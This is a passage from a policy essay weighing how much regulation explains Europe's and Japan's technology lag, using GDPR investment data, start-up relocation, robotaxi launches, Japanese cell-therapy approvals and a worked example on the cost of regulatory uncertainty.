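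The best reply to Bradford comes from a former member of the European Parliament, writing on Silicon Continent, who agrees that fragmentation matters but argues that regulation is part of it. The GDPR was supposed to replace national privacy laws with a common one, but it lets each country set its own rules in 15 areas. Small firms find those differences hardest to manage.

Annual venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU over the past decade and 0.7% in the United States, according to figures that Jia and colleagues cite. Suppose the GDPR had cut EU investment by 26% throughout that decade, a generous assumption because the measured fall covered only the law's first year. Without the law, EU investment would have been roughly 0.27% of GDP, which would have closed about a seventh of the gap with the United States. That would have been a worthwhile gain, but most of Europe's lag would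 still have had other causes.

Companies leaving Europe are weak evidence against its rules. EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, counts 147 start-ups founded in the EU that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 of which moved abroad, mostly to the United States (*Europe's TechReg Paradox*, 2025). A company that moves but keeps its European customers still has to follow the GDPR. Moving does give it easier access to investors, since the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion since 2013 and the EU has had 11.

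### Where firms went after governments loosened rules

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is too recent to judge its effect on investment, since 2026 is its first full year. Like the earlier investment figures, adoption rates from before the Act give little reason to blame regulation for Japan's lag. In a survey that Japan's communications ministry published in 2025, 26.7% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 59.2% in Germany and 68.8% in the United States. Germans were more than twice as likely as Japanese people to have used it, despite six years under the GDPR. Large foreign investments also preceded the Act. Microsoft promised $2.9 billion for AI and cloud computing in Japan in April 2024, more than a year before parliament passed it. Japan's market and demand for computing explain that decision better than the Act does, although Microsoft may have expected light regulation.

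Robotaxi companies went first to places with loose rules, then to places with many customers. Waymo opened in Phoenix before San Francisco, but the law was only part of the reason, because Arizona also has dry weather and wide streets. Waymo has now driven more driverless miles in California than in Arizona, Texas and Georgia combined. The law more clearly decided Tesla's location, because the company had no permit for driverless service in California and started its robotaxis in Texas.

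Britain's earlier start date may also have attracted firms. In October 2025, four months after ministers brought the pilots forward, Waymo announced it would come to London. But it had already chosen Tokyo in December 2024, without a similar change in Japanese law, which suggests it wanted large, rich cities. Looser rules can bring a foreign service to a country without bringing the industry, since Waymo can run cars in London while most of its engineers stay in California.

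Japan's conditional approval of cell and gene therapies did more for domestic firms. Japanese companies developed seven of the first eight products approved this way. One of these companies, SanBio, began in California in 2001, reorganised under a Japanese parent company around the time parliament changed the law, and listed its shares in Tokyo in 2015. But early approval has not yet made Japan the centre of the industry. Trials of CAR-T therapy, which alters a patient's immune cells to attack cancer, grew most in China. Chinese hospitals could start early trials without approval from the national drug regulator, and China also had many patients, lower costs and generous public funding. Lighter rules on trials probably helped China, but nobody has separated their effect from that of its other advantages.

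The EU's delay of its high-risk AI rules is only a few months old, so investment figures cannot yet show whether it helped.

### Why an unclear rule can cost more than a strict one

Investors can plan for a known cost, but an unknown one gives them a reason to wait. For example, a hypothetical start-up would earn €500,000 from a new product before compliance costs. A strict, clear rule would cost it €400,000, while a vague rule would be equally likely to cost it nothing or €600,000, depending on how a court interprets the rule next year.

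| | Launch now | Wait for the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, clear rule | €100,000 profit | No reason to wait |
| Vague rule | €200,000 average profit | €250,000 average profit |

The vague rule is cheaper on average, but under it the start-up does better by waiting for a ruling, because it can drop the product if the ruling is unfavourable. Under the strict rule it launches at once. It would also launch at once under the vague rule if waiting cost it more than €50,000, for instance because a rival launched first.

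Something similar may have happened with the GDPR. Jia and colleagues note that start-ups did not know which products complied, and that many large platforms they relied on announced their compliance plans only around the day the law took effect. The fall in investment was largest in the first six months. This could reflect uncertainty that faded as firms learned what the law meant, or a one-off adjustment to higher costs.

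Relaxations can create uncertainty too. American plant breeders relied on an exemption for gene-edited crops from 2020 until a court struck it down in 2024. European firms that prepared early for the AI Act spent money on duties the EU then postponed. A relaxation gives firms less reason to invest if they expect the next government or a court to reverse it.

Differing local rules also raise costs, as Nannini argued when the EU dropped its AI liability law. Suppose legal advice costs €50,000 in each of the EU's 27 countries, or €1.35 million in total. A single EU-wide rule would cost €200,000 even if it were four times as expensive to follow as one country's rules. A start-up facing 27 sets of rules might enter only two or three countries and never grow large enough to compete abroad. ELIAMEP (2026), a Greek think tank, argues that such fragmentation also makes it more expensive for European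 firms to raise money.

Firms sometimes ask for one strict rule. They may already meet it because a large market requires it, and a common rule spares them from designing several versions of a product. Some may also want to burden smaller rivals, which is the "regulatory capture" that David Sacks complained of.

In 2019, carmakers split over the Trump administration's plan to loosen federal emission limits and end California's power to set its own. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to meet limits nationwide that were stricter than the federal plan's. General Motors and Toyota backed the administration in court. Both groups wanted to avoid building different cars for different states, but they disagreed about which government should write the common rule.
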